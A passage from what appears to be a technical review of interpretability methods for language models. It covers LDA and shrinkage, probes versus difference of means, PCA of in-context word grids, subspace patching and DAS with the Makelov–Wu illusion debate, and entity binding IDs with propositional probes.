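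### More dimensions than examples

LDA needs an estimate of S_W, which is hard to get in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose we have 200 labelled states from Llama-2-7B, each with 4,096 dimensions, split between two roles. The states can vary around their two class means in at most 198 directions. In the other directions, of which there are at least 3,898, the within-class variance is zero, so S_W has no inverse. LDA can almost always find one of these directions that separates the two roles perfectly, even if the labels are random.

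The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes S_W with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

shrunk S_W = (1 − α) S_W + α (trace(S_W) / d) I

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of dimensions, and I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary LDA, and setting α = 1 gives the difference of means. In the invented example where words differ by chance, α = 0.1 would put LDA's direction 3.3° from the role axis.

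Researchers often set α with the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which computes it from the data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) does this to separate harmful from safe prompts. LDA beat the difference of means by only 0.5–0.8 points of F1, a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms. A better estimate of the scatter may therefore matter little when the class means are far apart.

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) considers even smaller samples. It estimates a single covariance matrix from the pooled deviations of examples from their class means, because two examples per class are too few to estimate a separate matrix for each class. Two examples deviate from their mean by equal and opposite amounts, so they show variation in only one direction.

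Another option is to reduce the states to their main principal components before running LDA. This makes S_W easier to invert, but it can discard information about the role. In the invented example, keeping only the first component would remove the role information that LDA needs.

Some coordinates of transformer states also have much larger means and variances than the rest. PCA depends on scale, so one such coordinate can determine the first component. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. Without this step, the estimated share for the noun–verb distinction in Pythia-1.4B was 12.4% instead of 8.6%, and its overlap with word identity was 2.3% instead of 0.6%. Rescaling changed almost nothing in the three models trained on the smaller BabyLM text collection.

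Rescaling the coordinates does not change how well ordinary LDA separates the classes, because S_W⁻¹ cancels the rescaling. With shrinkage, rescaling can affect the separation, because shrinkage adds the same amount of variance to every coordinate regardless of its scale.

### Checking that the direction carries the role

A direction that separates the training examples may do so for the wrong reason. One check is to test it on words that were not used to fit it, which shows whether it generalizes. Holding out only sentences is a weaker test. If "dog" appears in both the training and test sentences, a classifier may succeed by learning how "dog" in particular changes between subject and object. It could do this by using the interaction that Houghton and colleagues measured.

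Shuffling the labels shows how accurate the same procedure is when the labels carry no information about role. Houghton and colleagues shuffled "subject" and "object" separately within each noun, which kept the number of examples for every noun the same. Accuracy fell to 50–52% (chance is 50%), so overfitting doesn't explain the 80% and 84% accuracies. Shuffling labels across all nouns would be a less precise control, because it would also break any link between particular nouns and particular roles.

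A different control gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label to test how easily a classifier memorises words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that linear classifiers for word identity and grammatical form are more selective than small neural networks. A neural network's higher accuracy may come from its own capacity to learn, so that accuracy is weaker evidence about how the language model encodes the information.

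Testing on held-out words or shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound that is present throughout the dataset. If every subject is the second token and every object the fifth, LDA may find a direction for position, and that direction will still separate subjects from objects perfectly when new words fill the same template. The researcher has to vary role and position independently. For example, the dog does the chasing in both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog", but its position changes. A direction for "the one chasing" should group the two occurrences of "dog" together, while a direction for order should separate them.

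In natural text, a noun's role and its position usually don't vary independently. English subjects tend to come before the verb and objects after it, so the shared "role" direction that Houghton and colleagues found may partly encode whether a verb has already appeared. They tested whether the interaction between noun and role came from the preceding words. They trained a linear map on words outside their set of nouns to predict each word's state from the previous word's state, then applied it to the nouns. The map explained 8–15% of the interaction at the final layer. This test didn't cover the shared role direction, which may still partly reflect whether a verb has appeared.

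### LDA, difference of means and linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a weighted sum of a state's coordinates. It is usually a logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that if the states of each class are normally distributed with different means but the same covariance, logistic regression and LDA have the same ideal direction, and no other score separates the classes better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means also gives this direction if the shared covariance is equal in all directions.

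The difference of means has an advantage when data is limited, because it uses only averages, which are easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divides its topics into two halves, fits a direction to each, and measures the cosine between the two directions (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). For English text in one model, the average cosine was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic probes. The comparison used a fixed penalty on large weights (regularisation), and a stronger penalty might have made the probes more consistent. For Yoruba text in the same model, neither method was reliable, with averages of 0.11 and −0.02 respectively.

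The direction that best identifies a role may be a poor one for changing it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested this on 29 tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "The author near the senators". For each method, they found one direction from 400 examples, replaced a state's coordinate along that direction with the coordinate from a counterfactual sentence, and measured the shift in log odds towards the other answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the average shift was 3.42 for probes, 2.91 for the difference of means, 1.81 for PCA, 0.27 for LDA and 0.01 for a random direction.

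LDA's low score is surprising because, in theory, LDA and a probe have the same ideal direction. One likely reason is that LDA gives extra weight to directions with little variance, so its direction can be almost perpendicular to the actual difference between singular and plural states. Patching along it then barely moves the state from one toward the other. At an angle of 80°, for example, the patch moves the state only 3% of the way (cos² 80°).

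A shortage of examples can make this worse but doesn't fully explain it, because LDA also did poorly on the smallest model, where the 400 examples outnumber the 128 dimensions. The probes were strongly regularised, which pulls their direction towards the difference of means and, in tests on small models, generally increased their effect. The paper's LDA formula has no shrinkage, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a regularised version would have done much better.

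### The word grid

Although PCA ignores labels, researchers often use it to look for structure because two components are easy to plot. A well-known example is *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. It generated a sequence by starting at one word, repeatedly moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour, and recording each word reached. Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence. When the sequence was long enough, the model assigned most of its probability to valid neighbours of the current word.

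For each word, they averaged the model's states over the most recent 50 tokens, then applied PCA to the 16 averages. After 1,400 tokens, the first two components at layer 26 showed the words arranged in the grid, though the model had never seen it. To put a number on this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

E = the sum over neighbouring words i and j of ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average state of word i, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar states. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid and can then make valid predictions.

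They acknowledged that PCA plots can mislead, as another of their experiments shows. They arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order and generated sequences from it. The first two components still showed the normal order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model learned to predict neighbours in the scrambled ring, but a researcher who had plotted only the first two components would have concluded that it had not picked up the new order.

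Induction heads offer a simpler explanation for the accuracy on the grid. They copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Because the walk only moves between neighbours, that word is always a valid answer, and the model needs no map of the grid.

The previous-token heads in the same circuit can also explain the picture. In a random walk the previous token is always a neighbour, so these heads make each word's average state a mixture of that word and its neighbours.

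Suppose four words lie on a line, A–B–C–D, and their states are 1, 1, −1, −1 along one direction and 1, −1, 1, −1 along another. Adding the average of its neighbours to each word changes the first set of values to 2, 1, −1, −2, which now decrease in the order of the words on the line. The second set becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. Mixing strengthens gradual changes along the line and cancels differences between neighbours, so PCA finds the gradual changes. In a simulation that started from 16 random vectors, a single round of such mixing produced the grid.

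Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support this account. Turning off either the 32 strongest induction heads or the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy, but only turning off the previous-token heads destroyed the grid. However, mixing doesn't fully explain when the grid appears, because previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence and the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

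The model might still use the grid once it is there. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, the blogger jackransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid pattern from the model's states. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. But the grid subspace was found with PCA, which picks out the directions along which the 16 words differ most, so removing it may also make the words harder to tell apart. A random subspace of the same size contains almost none of that variation, so it is a weak control. A better control would remove an equal amount of variation between words that is unrelated to the grid.

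Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used sequences that mixed walks on two different graphs. PCA found both graphs at once, in perpendicular subspaces. They consider this hard to explain by copying alone, but neighbour mixing might still produce it, since each word would mix with its neighbours from both graphs. Patching late layers almost completely transferred the preference for one graph, although late patches can carry over a prediction the model has already made. Their steering experiment is stronger evidence, because adding the difference between the two graphs' states moved predictions towards the intended graph, while control vectors of the same length or from shuffled labels did not. They conclude that the model both infers the structure and copies earlier transitions.

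Predicting the next word in a walk is a poor test of whether a model uses the map that PCA shows, because the model can give a valid answer by copying. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models form this kind of geometry but have difficulty using it in further tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that giving a model solved examples first can help. Its test asks for a word two steps away on the graph and excludes pairs that appeared exactly two positions apart in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer from a single place. The model could still succeed without the map by looking up a neighbour and then a neighbour of that neighbour.

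## Patching a subspace, and when the result misleads

PCA, PLS and LDA find directions along which states vary with a role, but the model may not use those directions. To test whether it does, a researcher can patch only the part of a state that lies along them.

### The formula

Let h be the state in the original run and s the state at the same site in the run that supplies the replacement. If P projects onto the subspace, then

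new state = h + P(s − h)

The formula takes out the part of h that lies in the subspace and puts the matching part of s in its place. If P is the identity matrix, this is ordinary whole-vector patching. For a single direction v of length one, it becomes

new state = h + (v · s − v · h) v

In the rotated letter code from the first section, the first letter lies along the direction [0.6, 0.8]. CB is [0.2, 3.6] and AC is [−1.8, 2.6], and their coordinates along that direction are 3 and 1. Patching this coordinate from AC into CB subtracts two steps of [0.6, 0.8] from CB, which gives [−1.0, 2.0], the code for AB, with its first letter from AC and its second from CB.

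The complement of a subspace consists of all the directions perpendicular to it. Patching the complement means using I − P instead of P, which gives CC in this example. Two related operations need no second prompt. Ablating the subspace replaces h with h − Ph, and isolating it replaces h with Ph.

### Learning the subspace from the effect of the patch

PCA and LDA choose P by looking at the states alone. The researcher then patches with that P, and the patch may fail, so it is a real test. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead chooses P by its effect on the output. To find a single direction for the two box prompts, it works like this:

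1. Start with a random direction v at a chosen layer and position.
2. Patch the state from "Box M contains the" into the run on "Box Z contains the" along v, and record the probability of "stone".
3. Adjust v slightly to raise that probability, keeping the model's own weights fixed.
4. Repeat over many prompt pairs, then test v on new ones.

DAS therefore minimises

loss(v) = − the sum over prompt pairs of log p(counterfactual answer | run patched along v)

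For a larger subspace, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps the first few rotated coordinates. Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patched runs in which the model gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts.

In the comparison by Arora and colleagues in which LDA barely beat a random direction, DAS had the largest effect in all nine model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, it shifted the log odds by 9.95 on average, compared with 3.42 for linear probes, the next best method.

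DAS scored highest partly because it was the only method trained on the quantity being measured. It is also flexible enough to make a model produce arbitrary outputs. Arora and colleagues therefore ran each method on control tasks that paired inputs with arbitrary outputs, and adjusted its score based on the results. In Pythia-6.9B, the adjusted scores were 3.79 for probes, 2.85 for the difference of means, 2.48 for DAS, 1.50 for PCA, 0.34 for LDA and 0.02 for a random direction. After the adjustment, DAS led only in the three smallest models, which have up to 70 million parameters. Much of its original advantage may come from finding directions that change the output, whether or not the model normally uses them.

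### How an unused direction can change the output

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen. A patch along one direction changes the output only under two conditions. The two prompts must have different coordinates along the direction, because otherwise there is nothing to swap, and later layers must respond to a change along it. A direction that carries the variable meets both conditions. So can a mixture of two directions that each meet only one:

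- A disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it.
- A dormant direction has the same value in both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed.

Suppose a component's state has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant. The original prompt gives h = [−1, 0] and the source prompt gives s = [1, 0]. Later layers respond only to the second coordinate, which is 0 for both prompts, so patching the whole state doesn't change the output.

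We now patch along v = [1, 1]/√2, halfway between the two axes. The coordinate of s along v is 1/√2 and that of h is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Multiplying this difference by v gives [1, 1], and adding that to h gives [0, 1]. The patch raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1 and changes the output, although both prompts produce 0 there when unpatched. Since v has components along both axes, the difference in the first coordinate changes the second as well. Patching along either axis alone would have left the output unchanged.

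We can also describe the same example as two pathways that cancel. Let a be the coordinate along [1, 1]/√2 and b the coordinate along [1, −1]/√2. Both differ between the prompts, and both affect the output because it depends on the second original coordinate, which equals (a − b)/√2. In each natural state a equals b, so their effects cancel. The patch changes a but not b, so the effects no longer cancel.

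An MLP's neuron space can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 neuron values, which a matrix compresses into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space therefore have no effect on what the MLP adds.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier work found heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but that work found no significant contribution from it. The researchers used DAS to find one direction among this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names.

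The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100% the average difference is zero, and above 100% it favors the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
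| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. Patching a direction there that was calculated from the later heads' attention scores, without any training on the model's answers, also reduced the preference, by 111.5%. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as genuine and consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than MLPs. They also found the illusion in prompts that ask for facts.

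### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, a method they had developed. They argue that natural states also vary in disconnected directions, so a genuine direction can have a large disconnected part.

Their example is a tiny network from the original paper. An input x produces the hidden state [x, 0, x], and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the third unit gives the hidden state [1, 0, 5] and an output of 5. Patching along [1, 1, 0]/√2 instead gives [3, 2, 1], and the output is also 5.

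Wu and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, which left [0, 0.4, 0.2]. Patching along this vector only raises the output from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the full change. By this test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

However, the 20% figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula needs a vector of length one, and [0, 0.4, 0.2] has a length of 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives [1, 1.6, 1.8] and an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although a footnote in the reply states that it would increase the loss.

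The example still exposes a weakness in the test, because [1, 1, 0]/√2 now passes as well. The network has only one output number, so the part of any direction that affects the output lies along [0, 2, 1]. Makelov and colleagues had called the distinction between the two directions artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units swaps them. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

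Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patches flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure, and say their own studies routinely reach much higher accuracy, such as about 85% on a reasoning task with the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same behavior, so one that shifts half of the logit difference matters even if it flips few answers alone.

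Both points are fair. A researcher who looked only at flipped answers would have dismissed the MLP direction, and one who looked only at the logit difference could have mistaken the direction for part of the mechanism.

The remaining dispute is over what a successful patch of this kind reveals. Wu and colleagues regard cancelling pathways as real facts about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would hold its own copy of the variable and cancel it out. Cancelling pathways may well exist in the weights, but if their effects cancel on all ordinary prompts, they don't explain how the model answers those prompts. Geiger, one of Wu's co-authors, is also an author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

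### When the map can take any shape

DAS can only rotate the space, and some information may not lie in a flat subspace. A more general method would apply any reversible function φ to the state, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to return to the original space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the method uninformative. With no limit on φ, it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different hidden states. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible φ can work like a lookup table. It can identify each prompt from its hidden state, work out the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap, and return a state that makes the network give that answer. φ then performs the computation that the researcher attributes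 to the network.

Experiments on language models with random weights confirmed this. These models can't do the task with John and Mary, yet flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on it. In a smaller task, where a network judges whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, random networks reached over 80%. An earlier DAS study found the first layer easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more flexible maps.

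The problem does not arise for linear maps, but they can miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They found that simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm as training went on, so a map's complexity may itself be informative. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is also a useful check. If the search succeeds there, success on the trained model is little evidence of what the model has learned.

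### Removing directions that a probe can decode

A probe can decode a variable that the model never uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using strings such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. In the main version, each state had 64 numbers, and the strings had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting.

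Two variables describe the structure of a string. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is how far apart two tokens are in the tree formed by the nesting. In the main version, linear probes' predictions correlated at 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance. The researchers then ablated the probes' subspaces and measured accuracy on brackets whose partner was at least ten positions away.

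Removing the depth directions cost no accuracy in the harder versions of the task. The results for distance were:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The random subspaces show that the model is sensitive to losing dimensions, so a general tolerance for missing dimensions can't explain why removing two or eight distance dimensions does no harm.

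Attention knockout gave a very different result. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection cut accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection cut it by 0.014. The models therefore depend on attention reaching the right earlier position.

The model may still use depth and distance, though. The researchers fitted their probes to the final layer's output, after attention had already found the matching bracket, so removing a direction there can't show whether attention needed it earlier. When they removed the corresponding components from the attention head's queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions and by 0.89 with 32. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention probably uses these directions. But they report no comparison with random subspaces for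 this test, and removing 8 random dimensions from the residual stream had already done great damage.

The distance probe was also weak. Its R² was −0.17, so its squared error was larger than that of always guessing the mean. Removing its directions may have left much of the distance information in place. Training a fresh probe on the ablated states would show how much remained.

### Small subspaces that restore most of an answer

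Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a case where a small subspace does have a large effect in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of each of 34 relations, such as countries and their capitals, and asked it to complete another. They made corrupted prompts by, for example, shuffling the answers in the examples.

The researchers calculated the covariance between the model's states at the last token in layer 30 and the output vectors of the correct answers, much as PLS does with labels. They kept enough directions to account for 98% of this covariance (68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions) and patched them from the clean run into the corrupted run.

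| Patch | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement, 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Accuracy on the clean prompts was 66.0%, so the gap was 26 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching a 45-dimensional subspace closed 83.7% of the gap, while patching the complement lowered accuracy. The effect was weaker when the examples were translations and the model had to infer whether to answer in French or Spanish. In that task, patching 92 dimensions closed 40.5% of the gap, and patching the whole state closed 72.0%.

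Tang and colleagues interpret the subspace as carrying the relation, such as "capital of", but it may just carry the answer. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the researchers chose the subspace for its covariance with the answers' output vectors. If the clean run has already computed "Paris" by that layer, patching these directions would transfer "Paris" whether or not they also encode the relation. Patching the complement would have little effect because it excludes the directions most closely tied to the answer.

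Prompts about different entities could show whether the subspace carries the relation or the answer. For example, the source prompt could ask for the capital of France and the original prompt could ask something else about Japan. Patching the subspace should then produce "Tokyo" if it carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer. The study swapped relations but kept the same entity in both prompts, so both explanations predict the same result.

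Other evidence in the study favours the view that the subspace encodes the relation. The researchers wrote the same examples as symbols, as questions and as ordinary sentences. States grouped by relation rather than format within the subspace, but mainly by format in its complement. However, answers to the same relation are often alike (capitals are all cities), which could also produce the grouping by relation.

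The complement restored nothing in one comparison but carried useful information in another. In the second experiment, the researchers started from a prompt without examples and added the change that examples produce in the complement. Accuracy was 39% with the change from one example and 58% with the change from twelve. Adding the change in the subspace instead gave 51% and about 66%.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier part of a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B. The prompts gave pairs of descriptions and words, and the model then had to name the thing described by a phrase such as "Earth's natural satellite". They found their subspace by looking for coordinates where the middle and late layers agree, without using the answers.

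With 24 examples, patching this subspace around layer 40, halfway through the model, restored 91% of the log probability lost by corrupting the examples' descriptions and 88% of that lost by corrupting their words. Patching random subspaces of the same size restored much less. Keeping only this subspace preserved almost normal performance in most layers, so it holds enough information for the task. Removing it lowered the log probability of the right word by more than 1 in the most affected layers, which cuts the probability to less than 37% of its previous value. Performance did not collapse, however, so the model has other ways to reach the answer.

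### Controls for a claim about a subspace

The usual control for a subspace patch is to patch a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Tang and colleagues patched states from one relation into another and counted how often the model switched to the new relation's answer. The model switched 58.8% of the time when they patched their subspace and 2.3% of the time when they patched a random one, about the same as with no patch (2.5%).

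As with the word grid, a random subspace is a weak control, because patching 73 random dimensions out of 4,096 moves the state on average only about 13% as far as patching the whole vector. Tang and colleagues also tried a stricter control, a subspace fitted to an unrelated task, which produced a switch 3.3% of the time.

Patching the complement and the whole state can help expose a dormant pathway. If later layers respond linearly, the effects of patching a subspace and its complement add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the two-dimensional example, patching along [1, 1]/√2 changes the second coordinate by +1, patching the complement changes it by −1, and patching the whole state changes it by 0. A strong opposite effect from the complement is therefore a warning sign of a dormant pathway. For the MLP in GPT-2, patching the whole state had an effect of −8% and patching the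 direction had an effect of 46.7%, so patching the complement would have an effect of about −55% if the effects add.

This check fails when the same state also contains the genuine pathway. In the three-unit network, patching the complement of the mixed direction leaves the output unchanged because the signal in the third unit offsets the opposite effect of the second. Patching the complement of the genuine direction also leaves the output unchanged, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions.

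Held-out prompts guard against a different error, overfitting. A DAS direction in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 adjustable numbers, enough to fit peculiarities of a few hundred training pairs. Ideally, the held-out prompts differ from the training prompts in format as well as wording. Xu and colleagues used some of the concepts to learn a rotation from one example set's subspace onto another's. They then used the rotation to change the model's answer for the remaining concepts, which worked nearly as well as patching within a single set. But a dormant pathway that works on the training prompts may work just as well on new ones, so success on held-out prompts doesn't rule out the illusion.

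## How an entity and its attribute are marked as belonging together

A model needs some way to mark that Box Z and the coffee belong together. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that it attaches a matching "binding ID" to both members of a pair. They tested this on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open models from 2023, and later work on binding builds on these experiments.

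### Testing for a shared mark

Most of their prompts state where two people live. In one, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. The prompt then asks which city Bob lives in, and the right answer is "Bangkok". The names are the entities and the countries are the attributes. According to the hypothesis, the model does the following:

1. It numbers the pairs 0, 1 and so on, whatever names and countries they contain.
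2. At each name, it stores the name and the number of its pair.
3. At each country, it stores the country and the number of its pair.
4. When the question names Bob, it finds the country with the same number as Bob.

The model could also store "Alice" directly at the position of "France" instead of a number. Feng and Steinhardt tested which it does, using a test they call factorizability. Suppose a second prompt pairs Carol with Italy, and the researcher replaces the state at "France" with the state at "Italy" in every layer. If the copied state holds "Italy" and the number 0, the model should now output that Alice lives in Rome. If it holds "Italy" and "Carol", no country in the patched prompt is paired with Alice.

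LLaMA-30b behaved as if the states held numbers. After a patch that replaced only the first person's country, the model gave a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about that person, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. After a patch that replaced both the name and the country, the new name retrieved the new country, and a question about the old name produced roughly equal probabilities for all the answers.

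They kept the states at later words in the passage fixed during each patch, so the patch could not alter how the model had stored the other pair. They also found that the token after a name carries some of the binding information, so they always patched both.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested for position independence, meaning that the model does not match names with countries by where they stand in the text. LLaMA and Pythia use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys when an attention head compares them. The residual stream contains no added position vector, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a saved state's apparent position without changing the state. They gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until the names had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, although they would have switched if position determined the pairing.

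Moving the countries had a small effect, making those at later positions more likely answers whichever person the question named, so the researchers treat this as a bias unrelated to binding. To correct for it, they subtract each country's median log probability over all questions, then pick the country with the highest adjusted value.

The position test rules out a search by position when the model answers, but the binding ID itself might be a stored record of order. The researchers moved the states after the model had computed them, so a state could still contain a record that its country came second.

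### Binding IDs as added vectors

Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that the model simply adds the mark to the content:

state of name e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

state of country a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content vector and b is the binding vector. A name and its country share the number k, but b_E(k) and b_A(k) can be different vectors.

Nobody can observe b directly, because every state also contains some content. The difference between two binding vectors is easier to get:

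Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0) ≈ average state of the second country − average state of the first country

The countries are random in both places, so their content cancels on average. The researchers calculated this difference of means from 500 prompts and did the same for names.

Adding Δ_A(1) to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their marks, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answers.

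| Marks exchanged | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Changing twice as many states brought back the right answers, which would not happen if the added vectors worked by damaging the states. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more in every condition, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

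The model could also reason from the altered pairs. In a harder task, the question given to LLaMA-65b added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour one of the people likes. Accuracy was 73% for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging one kind of mark lowered both figures to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both kinds brought them back up to 71% and 77%.

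To see which other vectors can act as marks, the researchers gave both pairs the same mark, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a different candidate vector to each pair. The candidates were combinations of the difference vectors from prompts with three pairs:

candidate = η Δ(1) + ν Δ(2)

LLaMA-13b confused the pairs when their candidate marks were close together and reliably told them apart when the marks were far apart. This held even for negative values of η and ν, which give marks well outside the range of the three natural ones. Random vectors do not work as marks, so the usable ones seem to form a subspace, and the distance between two marks in it seems to determine how well the model can tell their pairs apart. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the marks, since a head's query–key product could measure this distance.

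### Other tasks and an exception

If the marks are abstract, those from one kind of prompt should work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt removed the marks from prompts about capitals and added marks estimated from other tasks. Each prompt contained three entity-attribute pairs, so chance accuracy was 33%.

| Source of the marks | Example | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|---|
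| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 88% |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 87% |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | The square is green | 71% |
| Biographies | A name followed by a one-sentence description | 47% |
| No marks | | 30% |
| Random vectors | | 31% |

The parallel lists show that the name and country don't need to be next to each other. Results were worst for biographies, where each description covers many tokens and the researchers had not expected an attribute vector to work. Exchanging marks within each task had a more reliable effect in larger models of both families.

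They also tested statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Swapping the marks reversed the answers almost perfectly, whichever two terms varied. But the third term was the same in both statements, so the model still only had to distinguish two pairs.

Multiple-choice questions worked differently. The prompt listed lettered options, "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so the researchers used Tulu-13b, a model further trained to follow instructions. In a second prompt, the letters swapped places while "Negative" and "Positive" stayed where they were.

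Patching just the end of each option word and the whitespace after it switched almost all the answers. If the state at "Negative" held only the word and the number 0, patching it between these prompts would change nothing, so these states must also carry information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. Word order can't explain why direct binding appears only here. The name also comes before the country in the capitals prompts, so the model could have copied the name in the same way.

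### Reading the pairs out of the model

If bound tokens carry matching marks, a researcher should be able to read what a passage says from those marks, without asking the model questions. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a tool built to do this for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the tool should extract WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

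The tool first identifies the names, countries, occupations and foods in a passage. For each possible value, such as "nurse", it has a vector equal to the average state for that value minus the average over all values of the same kind. It assigns a token the value whose vector has the highest dot product with the token's state at layer 20, or no value if all the products are below a threshold.

Next it has to decide which occupation belongs to which person. The difference vectors from 2023 can exchange marks, but they don't show how a name's mark relates to the mark of its attribute. Feng and colleagues therefore looked for a matrix H such that

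b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(j) is large only when k = j

They calculated H from the model's response to small changes, because an H trained on examples of bound pairs would have captured only the marks in those examples. They began with two pairs and moved each mark to the midpoint between its two values, so that the model could only guess. They then added x to the first name and −x to the second, and y to the first attribute and −y to the second. F(x, y) is the model's average probability of giving the right answers.

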